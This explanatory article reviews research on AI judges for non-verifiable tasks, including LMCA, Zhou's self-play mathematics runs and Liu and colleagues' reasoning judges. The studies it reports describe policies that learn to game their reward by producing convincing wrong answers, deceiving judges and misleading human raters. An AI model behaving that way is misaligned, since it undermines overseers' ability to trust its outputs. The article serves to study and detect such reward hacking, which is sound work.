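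Opus 5's index score of 73.6 combines its LMCA score with two smaller tests, DTBench and ACCoRD, so it is not a score for judging arguments. DTBench is nearly saturated, with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, getting 98% of its questions right. ACCoRD tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent, and consistent beliefs can still be wrong. If Opus 5 had full marks on both smaller tests, its LMCA score would be 56. No model is close to full marks on ACCoRD, so Opus 5's LMCA score must be somewhat higher than that.

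A judge can have a high LMCA score and a high false-positive rate, because the score doesn't reflect how lenient the judge is overall. Epoch AI explains that the score is the correlation between the judge's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. If the experts rate three critiques 0, 0.2 and 0.6 and a judge rates them 0.4, 0.6 and 1, the correlation is perfect, even though each of the judge's ratings is 0.4 higher. But if the judge accepts every critique it rates 0.5 or higher, it accepts the second one, which the experts considered poor.

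Leniency towards all texts may do little harm in training, because the algorithm compares each text only with other answers to the same question. Leniency towards one kind of text does harm. A correlation across the whole dataset can hide this bias, because it also reflects how well the judge tells apart critiques of completely different positions, a comparison that training never makes.

Judges could have a blind spot of this kind for new arguments, since the rubric doesn't directly reward newness. Even insight adds little to the grade. In the rubric's example, insight and good writing together might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. If 30 of the 1,461 critiques made a point that no earlier work had made, a judge could get all 30 wrong and still have one of the best scores on LMCA.

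The index has had little independent scrutiny. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built it in collaboration with Anthropic, whose model ranks first on it. Epoch AI takes its LMCA results from the index's public leaderboard and doesn't run the tests itself. Other researchers have to request access to the dataset, which also makes it less likely that developers have trained their models on the ratings.

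### Bad critiques with high marks

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* shows more directly what judges wrongly accept. The project trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, to predict the expert ratings in LMCA.

The judge answers with a single digit from 0 to 9 and does not write out any reasoning. Before it answers, it assigns a probability *p*(*d*) to each digit *d*, and its rating is the average Σ *d* *p*(*d*). Training only on this average could produce odd results, since a judge can reach an average of 5 by putting half its probability on 1 and half on 9. The researchers instead built a bell-shaped target around the expert's rating *y*,

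*q*(*d*) ∝ exp(−(*d* − *y*)²/2σ²),

and trained the judge to minimize −Σ *q*(*d*) log *p*(*d*), where σ sets the width of the bell. Near misses cost little under this rule, which makes sense because the expert ratings are themselves uncertain.

In a small test, leaving out the written reasoning raised Qwen's ranking loss only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. For Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge, the loss rose from 0.050 to 0.065.

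The researchers divided the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways. In one of the test sets, they looked at critiques that the expert had rated at 0.1 or below:

| Author of the bad critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

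Before training, the judge rated about 17 of the 58 bad critiques by models as excellent. Its false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 must have been higher. If a share *s* of these critiques scored at least 0.5, the average score of all 58 could be at most *s* + 0.5(1 − *s*). The average was 0.72, so *s* was at least 44%. The same calculation gives at least 24% for the human critiques.

One possible explanation is that the judge took the fluency and confidence of model-written prose as signs of quality. Another is that the LMCA researchers used AI judges to select model-written critiques for the dataset, and some got in because those judges overrated them. The researchers consider this selection fairly weak, and nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular. Still, the 29% is probably higher than it would be for critiques picked at random from a model's output.

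After training, none of the 100 bad critiques scored 0.9 or more, and the judge's ranking of critiques improved in all five test sets. A uniform drop in scores would not explain the better ranking. It could explain the first result, since the experts' average rating is not much above 0.3 and training would lower the judge's scores to match. There is no matching figure for how many good critiques still scored highly. Training closed about half the gap between the original judge and Opus 4.8.

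The judge may still have learned to distrust prose that sounds like a model's instead of learning to recognize weak arguments. That could work well on LMCA, because models wrote a disproportionate share of its weak critiques, while the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. It would not help in training a policy, where a model has written every text the judge compares.

The researchers had the judge rate rewritten versions of the critiques. Its improvement from training persisted on the rewrites, so it had not just memorized the wording of the training examples. It also rated the rewrites very close to the originals, as it had before training. But a rewrite can preserve a confident tone or a familiar structure, and the researchers say the judge may still rely on superficial cues that survive paraphrasing.

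The judge may also have been misled by the critique's content rather than its style. Any faithful paraphrase of Critique 1 would still include the objection that Premise 1 contains an "ought", and a judge that associates this objection with good philosophy would overrate every version.

Translations into Mandarin gave mixed results. In two of the five test sets, the trained judge did worse on them than the original judge had. The cause may have been too little training. In a follow-up on one test set, the researchers trained for twelve passes through the data instead of three:

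| Test critiques | Loss before training | Loss after 3 passes | Loss after 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer run trained on only 262 critiques, compared with 343 in the shorter one. A few hundred expert ratings were enough to halve the judge's ranking loss, at least in this test set. This suggests the original model could already recognize much of what makes a critique good but did not apply it when asked for a rating. However, the follow-up covers only one of the five divisions of the data, and agreement with the experts here largely means agreement with Cooper.

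Showing a judge a few rated examples may have some of the same effect without any training. Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new critique of a position. A second model then rates it after seeing the rubric and the existing critiques of that position with their ratings. They describe the results as fairly accurate. The examples partly protect the judge in the way a reference answer would, because it can see that an expert rejected a tempting mistake. The examples don't require the judge to prefer critiques that resemble the best one, but whether it does so anyway is an open question.

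### Nonsense with a literary sound

The bad critiques in LMCA make claims that a reader can check. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested OpenAI's models on text that makes hardly any such claims. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a report by the news agency AFP, describes his experiment.

Heilig started from a plain text about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He altered it repeatedly with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate the results for literary quality out of 10. The most extreme versions were close to gibberish. One has an "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" and ends with "Photons whispering prayers". The models rated such text highly, and Heilig found that they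 consistently preferred nonsense, even with reasoning switched on.

These sentences fail the test that Cohen borrowed from Brown, because "photons not whispering prayers" is just as plausible as the original. But Heilig asked about literary quality, and a poem doesn't have to make a checkable claim. A high mark for a strange sentence shows questionable taste, but it isn't clearly a mistake about truth.

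He also found that adding nonsense to an argument could change a model's verdict on it in either direction. Because nonsense sometimes lowers the score, a policy trained on that score would be less likely to learn to add nonsense than if it always helped. But a policy that tried many kinds of nonsense could still find the kinds that raise the score.

This evidence is preliminary. Heilig's work had not been peer reviewed at the time, and the AFP report gives no scores, so we can't tell how large the effect on arguments was. After he published a similar experiment earlier, he noticed GPT describing some of his phrases as a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had taught it to recognize them. Such training would protect a judge against the published phrases but not against new ones.

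Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, accepts that nonsense can disrupt a model's judgment but doubts that humans are very different. He may be right, but a human reader's weakness for grand phrases rarely becomes a training signal for millions of texts. Heilig told AFP that such effects could spread between models when developers use them to judge each other's work, and that he had seen this in his own tests.

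### Flaws inside a long paper

An LMCA judge reads a short position and a critique that points to a particular weakness, whereas a judge of whole essays has to find the weakness itself. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested this harder task by damaging the logic of real papers and checking whether AI reviewers became more critical.

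They started with 133 papers accepted at major conferences on AI and language technology. Accepted papers are not flawless, but most of them should have reasonably sound logic. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then made three kinds of damaging edit:

- **Findings:** The edited paper draws a stronger or different finding from the same conclusions. One paper claimed that its method beat text-only baselines and earlier speech methods. The altered version claims that it beats all existing models.
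- **Conclusions:** The edited paper reports a conclusion that no experiment supports. For example, a paper with a 5% gain in accuracy now also mentions "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- **Results:** The edit weakens a result but leaves the conclusions as they were. In one paper, ChatGPT's consistency score falls from 0.907 to 0.807.

This produced 391 damaged versions. Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, passive sentences or a different layout. These show how much reviews vary when the text changes but the logic doesn't.

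Twelve automatic reviewers wrote reports on the original and altered papers. Some were ordinary models given a reviewing prompt, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Others used several cooperating agents or had extra training on human reviews. For each report, the study measured the overall score, the share of positive comments, and the number of comments related to the paper's logic. A reviewer that noticed the damage should have given a lower score, made fewer positive comments, and said more about the logic.

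None of the twelve reacted significantly more to the damaging edits than to the harmless ones on any of the three measures. To compare reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych calculated

*z* = |*D* − *H*| / σ,

where *D* is the average change in the reviews after damaging edits, *H* is the average change after harmless edits, and σ is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. They averaged *z* over the three measures. The best reviewer reached 0.126, so broken logic changed its reviews by about an eighth of the variation that harmless edits caused. Because the formula ignores the direction of the difference, even this small figure may include changes in the wrong direction.

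To check the method, they built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score. It reached 1.702, and its reaction was significant on all three measures, so the method can detect a reviewer that notices flaws. But this was an easy case, because the artificial reviewer otherwise only paraphrased its report on the original paper, whereas the real reviewers wrote every report afresh. If a real reviewer caught a flaw only occasionally, the ordinary variation between its reports might hide the effect.

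Some of the planted flaws may have been too minor to deserve a lower score. Three researchers with experience in the field checked a sample and judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they agreed with each other on this only a little more than chance would predict. They also saw the edits highlighted, so their verdicts don't show how often a human reviewer would spot the flaws unaided. Many people could miss a change from 0.907 to 0.807 in one cell of a table.

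Other researchers have reported that GPT-4o-mini finds around 40% of the errors in scientific papers. Dycke and Gurevych think the difference is due to the kind of error. A model can recognize a misprinted standard formula from memory, but to discover that a conclusion claims more than the results support, it has to compare two parts of the same paper. If they are right, a judge's ability to catch well-known mistakes is a poor predictor of how it will handle an unfamiliar argument, where memory helps less.

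The models in the study are old, and LMCA scores have improved so much since GPT-4o that current models may not fail as badly. But success on LMCA doesn't show that they would pass. Recognizing that a critique has identified a real flaw is easier than finding the flaw in a long text without a hint, which is what a judge has to do when it grades essays without a reference answer.

Harmless edits also changed the reviews a great deal. In a sample of 48 papers, Dycke and Gurevych compared the assertions in each reviewer's report on the original with those in its reports on the harmlessly edited versions. The two reports shared between 27% and 57% of their combined assertions, depending on the reviewer. This kind of variation doesn't favour bad arguments over good ones. A developer can reduce it by averaging several reports, but averaging doesn't help with a flaw that the reviewer misses every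 time.

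## What happens when a model is trained against a judge that has no reference?

Tests like LMCA use fixed texts, but the policy's texts change during training, so a judge's false-positive rate can rise even if the judge stays the same. To measure this, a researcher needs a hidden check, which is a test of correctness that neither the judge nor the policy has access to. School mathematics makes such a check possible because every problem has a known numerical answer.

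### Self-play on school mathematics

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou of the Institute of Science Tokyo trained models on their own verdicts, a method called self-play. The main runs used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a collection of word problems for schoolchildren. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model judged each answer. It saw the problem, the final answer and a short account of the working, but no reference answer. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance.
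3. For each problem, the program paired an answer the judge had accepted with one it had rejected.
4. The training algorithm made the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

Zhou kept the policy weak by switching off its extended reasoning and requiring answers in a fixed format. The policy got about 20% of the problems right, although the same model solves 93% of them when allowed to work through them. The hidden check compared each final answer with the dataset's answer on 1,319 test problems not used in training.

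Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% during training, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge was already accepting far too many answers before training, and the gap between the two figures grew from 51 to 74 percentage points.

The judge might have become more lenient, since it was the same model as the policy. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing. The later wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

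In a control run, Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but rewarded answers for being correct. The gap moved by less than one point and accuracy rose by three. When the judge's verdicts were the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward, not the training algorithm. The main evidence against the judge is the rise in pass rate. Flat accuracy is weak evidence, because even rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only three points in such a short run.

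The judge's prompt told it to solve each problem independently, but it had to reply with only two scores and an explanation, in roughly 200 words at most, which put it at a disadvantage. Even when it was also told to recompute the answer and reject it when uncertain, its false-positive rate was 72%. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's did work, but this requires a judge that can solve the problem.

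### Where the gap comes from

Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *T* the judge's true-positive rate and *F* its false-positive rate. The judge's pass rate is then

*p* = *aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*.

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

*p* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*F* − *a*(1 − *T*).

The first term counts the wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts the correct answers that it rejects. The second term can only reduce the gap, and *F* cannot exceed 1, so

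*p* − *a* ≤ 1 − *a*.

One run started with *a* = 0.209, *F* = 0.651 and *T* = 0.964, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. After training, *F* had risen to 0.906, while *T* had barely changed. Almost all of the growth in the gap came from wrong answers that the judge had started to accept.

As stated, this bound always holds because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. An experiment could refute a version that sets *a* to the accuracy before training, because training might lower accuracy and let the gap exceed that ceiling. The more interesting finding is that the gap reached 0.735, close to the ceiling of 0.791.

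### Why more judges did not help

If the policy had only learned the quirks of one judge, other judges should have rejected its wrong answers. Zhou gave the same answers to larger models and to models from other developers, none of which had been used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model accepted in the run with the mildest effect.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
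|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The largest Qwen judge did better than the smaller ones, but it still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers. All of these judges are small by the standards of 2026, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do.

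More surprisingly, the panel in the last row accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, barely fewer than Llama accepted alone, even though all three members had to accept an answer for it to pass. If the three had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted about 47%. Over three runs, the panel's average rose from 44% to 65%.

Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose that half of the wrong answers look convincing, and that each of three judges accepts a convincing one with probability 0.9 and an unconvincing one with probability 0.1. If all three must accept an answer, the panel accepts 0.9³, or 73%, of the convincing wrong answers and almost none of the others, so its false-positive rate is 36.5%. Each judge alone accepts half of the wrong answers, so independent mistakes would give the panel a rate of only 0.5³,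 or 12.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, the panel accepts 73% of them.

The same reasoning applies to majority votes and any other rule under which an extra vote in favour can never turn acceptance into rejection. But it assumes that every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it is. Zhou found only moderate correlations between the judges' mistakes, from 0.29 to 0.38, so the judges were not responding to plausibility alone. A panel of judges with more varied weaknesses might do better.

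Using the panel as the reward did not help either. The policy learned to satisfy all three members, and the share of its wrong answers that they accepted unanimously rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Training a Qwen policy against a Llama judge left a gap of 40 points, which is still large but smaller than the 61 points that Qwen's own judge produced on the same problems.

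### When little hacking appeared

The bound predicts that a policy which is nearly always right has little to gain from fooling its judge. The results fit this prediction:

| Setting (Qwen3-4B) | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, reasoning switched off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| School mathematics, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
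| TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

TruthfulQA is a set of factual questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The gap on this set was negative because the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were true.

The gap with full reasoning was small because there were few wrong answers for the judge to accept. After training, the judge still accepted 54% of them. A developer who saw only the gap might wrongly trust this judge on harder questions, where the policy makes more mistakes.

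Chance also affects the outcome. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, changing only the random choices. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, it ended at 60% and 64%. Training can only reinforce convincing mistakes that the policy happens to write, and in those two runs it may not have written enough of them. A single run in which the pass rate doesn't rise is therefore poor evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

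Zhou's programming test partly answers the objection that no developer would switch off a policy's reasoning. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems with its reasoning on, and then judged them. Picking the program the judge rated highest, instead of one at random, raised the share that worked only from 27% to 29%. Most of the programs were wrong, and this selection alone, without any training, widened the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth from 20 to 59 points.

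### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons at length before scoring might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using everyday instructions that included requests for essays and advice. These have no answer key, so the researchers used gpt-oss-120b's judgments as the ground truth and called it the gold-standard judge.

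The gold-standard judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges learned to give only a score, while others learned to write out their reasoning first by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training a policy, and the gold-standard judge scored that policy's answers to 1,000 new instructions.

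Training against judges that gave only a score led to ordinary reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were trained against, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model did not prevent it, and neither did giving the judge a rubric that the gold-standard judge had written for each instruction.

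With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising to the end of training. The judges' accuracy on fixed texts would not have predicted this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only scores reached 87.8 for agreement with the gold-standard judge, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9. Yet of the two, only the reasoning judge, when used for training, led to policies that the gold-standard judge rated highly. This is a reason for caution about LMCA, since a judge that rates existing critiques accurately may still be a bad one to train against.

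When reasoning judges learned only from the gold-standard judge's scores and not its reasoning, the policies trained against them hacked them. Judges that wrote about 40 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning were also easier to hack than those that wrote 200, and those that wrote nearly 1,000 gave the best results.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the high scores came from text that deceived the judges, not from better answers. The policy built on Llama-3.1-8B did this consistently in the more than 100 examples they checked by hand. Its gold-standard scores climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps of training and then shot up, which suggests that it had found a method that worked. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's prompt several times to guard against the deception, without success.

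The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the experiment. When GPT-4.1 graded the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, this small policy scored 89.6%, while Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model, scored 85.2%. Policies built on the other two starting models did not do as well on that section.

The gold-standard scores probably rose because the reasoning judges had inherited the blind spots of the gold-standard judge they imitated, so a policy that learned to fool them could fool it too. The judges that gave only scores had different weaknesses, so the gold-standard judge could still detect problems in the writing of policies trained against them. If this is right, the gold-standard check failed in the run that looked successful.

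### The dispute over misleading human raters

Before these experiments, the best-known evidence of this kind concerned human raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict human ratings and then scores the policy. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

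Training against a reward model trained on general human preferences raised the raters' approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed accuracy. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers from before and 70.2% of those from after. With a reward model built for the task, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and on a programming task it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

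In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute what these figures show. They examined the code for the story task and found that the reward model never saw the story and the policy saw only the beginning of it. By GPT-4o's estimate, the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. The policy could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognized it, so sounding persuasive was almost the only way to get a higher reward.

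Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy model and asked it to reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward model's information was deliberately limited, because human raters also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions this.

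The critique has gaps too. The researchers reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. In one run, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but cut the stories short again. The policy learned little, yet the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation, as the post's summary claims it is. Still, the original result looks fragile. The raters in 2024 did accept more wrong answers after training, but it is now much less certain that ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

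The corrected run is also evidence against reading Zhou's result too broadly. Accuracy rose even though the reward model still had no answer key and the policy began with about half its answers wrong, which left plenty of room for hacking. The bound limits how large the gap can become, but it doesn't predict that a policy will reach that limit. Access to the evidence probably helped the reward model, but it can't be enough to prevent hacking, since Zhou's judge also had everything it needed in the text of each problem.

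### From school mathematics to philosophy

The same arithmetic applies to essays. If quality and score both run from 0 to 1, the average score can exceed the average quality by at most 1 minus the average quality. Expert ratings in LMCA average a little above 0.3, so a policy that wrote critiques of that quality could in principle be overrated by almost 0.7. TruthfulQA would be reassuring here only if most of the policy's arguments were already good.

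It is much harder to tell whether the gap is growing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

In these terms, reward hacking raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. The researcher can measure true quality in school mathematics with the hidden check, but has no such measure for an essay on free will and sees only the total of quality and bias.

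One way around this is to compare two judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another developer. If one judge always scored higher by the same amount, the two scores would still rise and fall together. So when the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's score falls, hacking is a good explanation.

A small gap between two judges' scores does not rule out that the policy is exploiting both. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the true quality and leaves only the difference between the judges' biases, plus noise. If the policy learns to exploit a weakness that both judges share, their biases grow together and the gap stays small. Something like this seems to have happened with Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges.

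Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied a version of the two-judge method to medical and scientific answers, which are more like essays than arithmetic problems are. The training judge marked each answer against a rubric written for that question, and a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked its marks. At each stage, the researchers counted how many of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three models rejected.

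That share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and stayed between 15% and 21% when gpt-oss-120b was. The stronger judge made a large difference, which is more encouraging than Zhou's results. But the two judges made much the same kinds of mistake. In about a sixth of the cases, the answer stated the right claim but left out the reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion also required. In a philosophical essay, the omitted part would often be the argument.

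The rubric caused a separate problem. After training with gpt-oss-120b on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate and far less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and little penalized errors.

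Here the warning came from the judges without a rubric. That is consistent with Zhou's findings, because the policy had never trained against those judges. They might have been just as easy to exploit if used as the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues also concede that their panel consists of models, which may share weaknesses with the judges they were checking.

The experiment closest to philosophy is from Google DeepMind. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model on 156 moral dilemmas taken from four nineteenth-century novels. For each dilemma, the model argued from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. It wrote eight arguments at a time and compared every pair for quality, in both orders. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward.

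The judge had seemed fairly accurate when the researchers tested it beforehand on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. It agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time on the pairs where its verdict did not depend on the order of the arguments.

After training, the policy used words such as "must" and "should" much more often, and the reward favoured them more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured. It used "because" less often, along with concessions such as "even if". It also used "may" and "might" more often, so it did not simply become dogmatic. But it justified claims and weighed objections less, and delivered verdicts more.

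The model's moral judgment did not improve along with its style. When the options in ambiguous dilemmas appeared in reverse order, it changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. It also accepted the user's framing of a situation slightly more often. Its accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable, a test that needs no AI judge, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that training can make a model's moral verdicts more consistent without making them better.

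This is only suggestive evidence about philosophical prose. The model was small, the fall in accuracy was modest, and the researchers trained each version only once, although two variants showed the same broad pattern. Choosing the moral of a fable is a different skill from writing a sound argument, so the policy's arguments could have improved while its fable score fell. No human rated those arguments in this study. To find out whether they improved, experts would have to rate arguments from before and after training without knowing which were which, much as Cooper and colleagues rated their critiques.

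## Can a judge tell whether an argument is new?

A developer who wants original arguments could give extra marks for newness. The judge would then have to recognize new arguments, and a policy could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes about newness just as it exploits mistakes about quality. Whether a new argument deserves marks before anyone knows if it is sound is a separate question.

Newness is harder to judge than clarity because it depends on earlier work as well as the text. The same page could be new in 1950 and old in 2026. A careful reader can work out an argument's central step from the text, but not whether someone has already taken it. For that, an AI judge that sees only the text has to rely on what it learned in training.

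### Four kinds of newness

An essay on the Aunt Dahlia argument could be new in any of these ways:

- It could reach a new conclusion, for example that such arguments refute Hume's principle for some moral words but not for others.
- It could add a new premise. Critique 3 needs the claim that Premise 2 hides an "ought", and an author might defend that claim with a new account of truth.
- It could take a new route to a known conclusion. If every earlier critic had looked for a hidden "ought", it would be new to object that nobody could know Premise 2 without already knowing the conclusion.
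- It could put Critique 3's point in new words.

New wording alone doesn't make an argument new, because the central step is the same. An author can also reach a new conclusion without a new argument, for example by replacing Aunt Dahlia with a prophet who believes that the king ought to abdicate. Perhaps nobody has argued for that king's abdication in this way, but the argument is the old one with different names.

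Studies of research ideas often use a looser standard. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) surveys definitions and counts an idea as novel if it introduces an unknown element, combines known elements in an unseen way, or applies them in a new context. The prophet version might get some credit for applying known elements in a new context.

### Judges and experts prefer different questions

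A question's novelty is simpler to judge than an argument's, because a question doesn't commit its author to an answer. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) built a benchmark, RQ-Bench, from 1,434 research questions behind 746 recent computer-science papers. Language models reconstructed each question from the paper's contributions and the gaps it addressed in earlier work. Six models then read the earlier papers and wrote five questions of their own for each original.

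Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on three criteria. They scored each question separately, then scored the paper's question and a model's five questions side by side. A model won if both judges scored its best question above the paper's. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six, had these win rates:

| Criterion | Scored separately | Scored side by side |
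|---|---|---|
| Non-obviousness | 27.2% | 49.1% |
| Originality | 38.4% | 46.0% |
| Addressing a gap | 53.2% | 63.4% |

GPT-5.5 lost on non-obviousness about 14% of the time under both methods. Side-by-side scoring mostly turned ties into wins.

These win rates overstate the judges' preference for the model's questions, because five of them were compared with a single other question. A judge that ranked the six questions at random, with no ties, would put one of the model's questions first in five out of six cases.

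The comparison with human experts is more informative. In 50 cases, two experts compared the paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, without knowing which was which. They judged only how non-obvious the questions were.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
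| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts and the judges clearly had opposite preferences overall. But the experts are an unreliable standard for any single question, because they gave the same verdict in 60% of cases, and their overall preferences would have produced about 49% agreement by chance.

The papers were also among the most cited in their fields. A judge trained on one of them might rate its question as less surprising for that reason, even if the question was new when the paper was published.

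### How narrowness can pass for novelty

The experts complained that many of the model's questions were narrow, often just a small change to one of the earlier papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to detect this by measuring how similar each question was to the earlier papers. But the questions from the published papers were closer to the earlier papers than the model's questions were, so the measure would have marked the published questions as the narrower ones.

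They then asked the two judges directly how closely each question was tied to a single source, this time comparing the paper's question with the least source-bound of GPT-5.5's five. In side-by-side scoring, both judges found GPT-5.5's question broader in only 1.9% of cases, while at least one judge found it narrower in 85.4%. Having five chances should have helped the model here too, yet its questions were still usually rated narrower, so this result is more convincing than the win rates for novelty. The judges could recognize narrowness when asked about it, but they didn't mark questions down for it when judging novelty.

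A narrow question may score well because each added detail makes it less likely that anyone has asked it before. "Does the Aunt Dahlia argument still work if she is sometimes wrong about cricket?" may well be new, but it is not very interesting. A policy rewarded for newness could learn to add such details to its arguments until no earlier text matched them.

A second experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers removed some restrictive instructions from Gemini's prompt, it wrote broader questions, and their average score for being source-bound fell from 1.00 to 0.47. But Gemini, acting as judge, also rated the broader questions lower for originality (1.90, down from 2.39) and non-obviousness (1.46, down from 1.81).

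Narrowness explains less of the experts' preference than Sinhahajari and colleagues claim. They stress that the judges' verdicts on narrowness matched Expert 1's verdicts on non-obviousness in 72% to 76% of cases, but the match with Expert 2 was only 46% to 50%. Always choosing the paper's question would have matched both experts more often, 78% and 56% of the time. In 50 new cases, the experts still preferred the paper's question to Gemini's broader ones 62% and 56% of the time, so they must also have been responding to something else.

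### Judges that see related work

The obvious remedy is to show the judge the earlier work. Schopf and Färber's benchmark, RINoBench, does this for 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Reviewers had already scored the papers for novelty, and the benchmark keeps only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed. Seven models, including GPT-5, read each idea with the titles and abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average, and rated its novelty from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel").

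No model correctly gave a 1 to any idea. Only 15 of the 277 test ideas deserved a 1, so this is limited evidence of how the models score the worst ideas. But they also avoided 2s and 5s, and mostly gave 3s and 4s. The best models were off by 0.93 points on average. Judging by the mix of scores in the test set, a judge that gave every idea a 3 would have been off by only 0.86.

The models' explanations were much better than their novelty scores. By GPT-4.1's count, GPT-5 made about 90% of the points that reviewers had made about what was already known. But it could name the right precedents and still give the wrong score, so a well-informed explanation is a poor reason to trust the score.

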